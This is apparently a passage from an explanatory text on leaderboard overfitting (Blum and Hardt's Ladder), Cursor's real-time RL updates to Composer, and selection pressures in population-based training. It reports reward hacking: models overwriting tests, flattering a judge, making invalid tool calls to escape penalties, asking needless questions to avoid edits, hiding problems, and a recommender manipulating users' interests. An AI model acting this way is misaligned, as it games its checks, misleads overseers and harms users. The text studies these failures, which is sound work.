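If the best published error rate is 0.30, a submission with an error rate of 0.296 gets back 0.30, so the participant learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement. A submission with an error rate of 0.284 gets back 0.28.

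Let $R_t$ be the best error rate published after $t$ submissions, and let $R_{\mathcal D}(f_i)$ be the error rate that submission $i$ would have on unlimited new data of the same kind. With a suitable step size, $n$ hidden answers and $k$ submissions, the Ladder guarantees with high probability that

$$\max_{t \le k}\;\Bigl|\,\min_{i \le t} R_{\mathcal D}(f_i) - R_t\,\Bigr| \;\le\; C\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

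for some constant $C$. The published best is therefore never far from the true error rate of the best submission so far. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this limit by only 13%. Under the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, a competition platform, the attack's error grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a thousandfold increase in submissions can multiply it by about 32 until it approaches its maximum.

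The proof works because the published error rate can fall only a limited number of times. With a step size of 0.01, it can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The participant therefore learns little about the hidden answers and can't adapt much to their peculiarities.

Blum and Hardt also developed a version that chooses the step size automatically, by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. It resisted the attack, and on 1,785 submissions from a real competition it produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's. The guarantee is weaker if participants use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

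The Ladder doesn't protect against a flaw in the grader, because $R_{\mathcal D}$ uses the same scoring rule as the leaderboard. Suppose a coding program overwrites the tests and reduces its error rate from 0.40 to 0. The drop is much larger than one step, so the Ladder publishes the new score. The score is also accurate by the Ladder's standard, since overwriting the tests would work just as well on new bugs.

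Coarse scores could still make some systematic flaws harder to find. If a flattering phrase improves a judge's score by only 0.004, a participant who tries it alone sees no change, though several such phrases together might improve the score by more than 0.01. Honest improvements of 0.004 would be just as hard to detect.

The Ladder is better suited to choosing between finished models than to training one. Training requires feedback that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, but the Ladder gives the same response to every submission that doesn't clearly beat the best score so far.

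### Updating a model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

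A company with enough users can update its model often and still use large batches, as Cursor does. Cursor needs large batches because users' reactions are noisy. Its developers say that frequent updates also keep the training data close to what the current model would produce. They say older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. By this argument, updating less often could increase over-optimisation if the model keeps learning from old data.

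Composer's developers report two hacks. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so this let Composer avoid a negative reward. They fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Discarding feedback can create a loophole when the model's behaviour determines which examples are discarded. A discarded example doesn't directly reinforce an invalid call, but if training makes most valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, invalid calls become relatively more common. Random spot checks don't have this problem.

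In the other hack, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is useful when a request is unclear, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary questions. The developers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward function before the decline went further.

Both repairs changed which behaviour the reward favoured. Frequent releases may have helped the developers notice the problems sooner, but they also gave the model more chances to learn from the flawed rewards. This is Cursor's own account, and it doesn't compare frequent updates with slower ones. The developers argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated grader, so attempted hacks reveal faults in the reward. Hacks can reveal faults this way only if users notice the behaviour and their reactions reflect it.

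Batches are most useful when designers improve the grader between them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies training in rounds, using a larger model in place of human raters. As the reward model improved over successive rounds, the policy exploited it less, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

Cursor expects its feedback to become less frequent. Users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, but agents that work on longer tasks might get feedback only every few hours. Users would then judge the complete result instead of a single edit, and their feedback could still reward an agent for hiding a problem along the way.

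### Selecting between models

Testing each version before release also selects between models, which can favour behaviour that training doesn't reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this with agents trained only on their immediate reward.

At each step, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

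| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Agents with a one-step horizon learned to defect, as intended, when trained with a basic policy gradient method.

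The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents at once. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. An agent that happens to cooperate tends to score higher than its rivals, so this outer loop copies it. Many agents learned to cooperate, although each one's own training still favoured defecting.

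This happened more when the population was larger, because a larger population was more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent. It also happened more when selections were more frequent, so selecting less often would give some protection.

Cooperation spread even when selection took place after every step and considered only the latest reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward probably includes the benefit of that earlier choice. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a one-step horizon kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

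Suppose a designer trains 20 copies of the coding agent with MONA, so that no command earns credit for later test scores. If the designer then keeps the copies with the best final scores each week, any copy that happens to overwrite the tests is more likely to be kept, so the selection brings back the incentive that the short horizon removed.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits the next agent to arrive. In the cooperation task, swapping reduced unwanted cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

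By contrast, context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. The system recommended articles and earned a higher score when it correctly predicted what users would click. It could also raise its score by changing users' interests or driving away users who were hard to predict. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among systems with the same accuracy, those with population-based training caused larger changes only when accuracy exceeded 60%.
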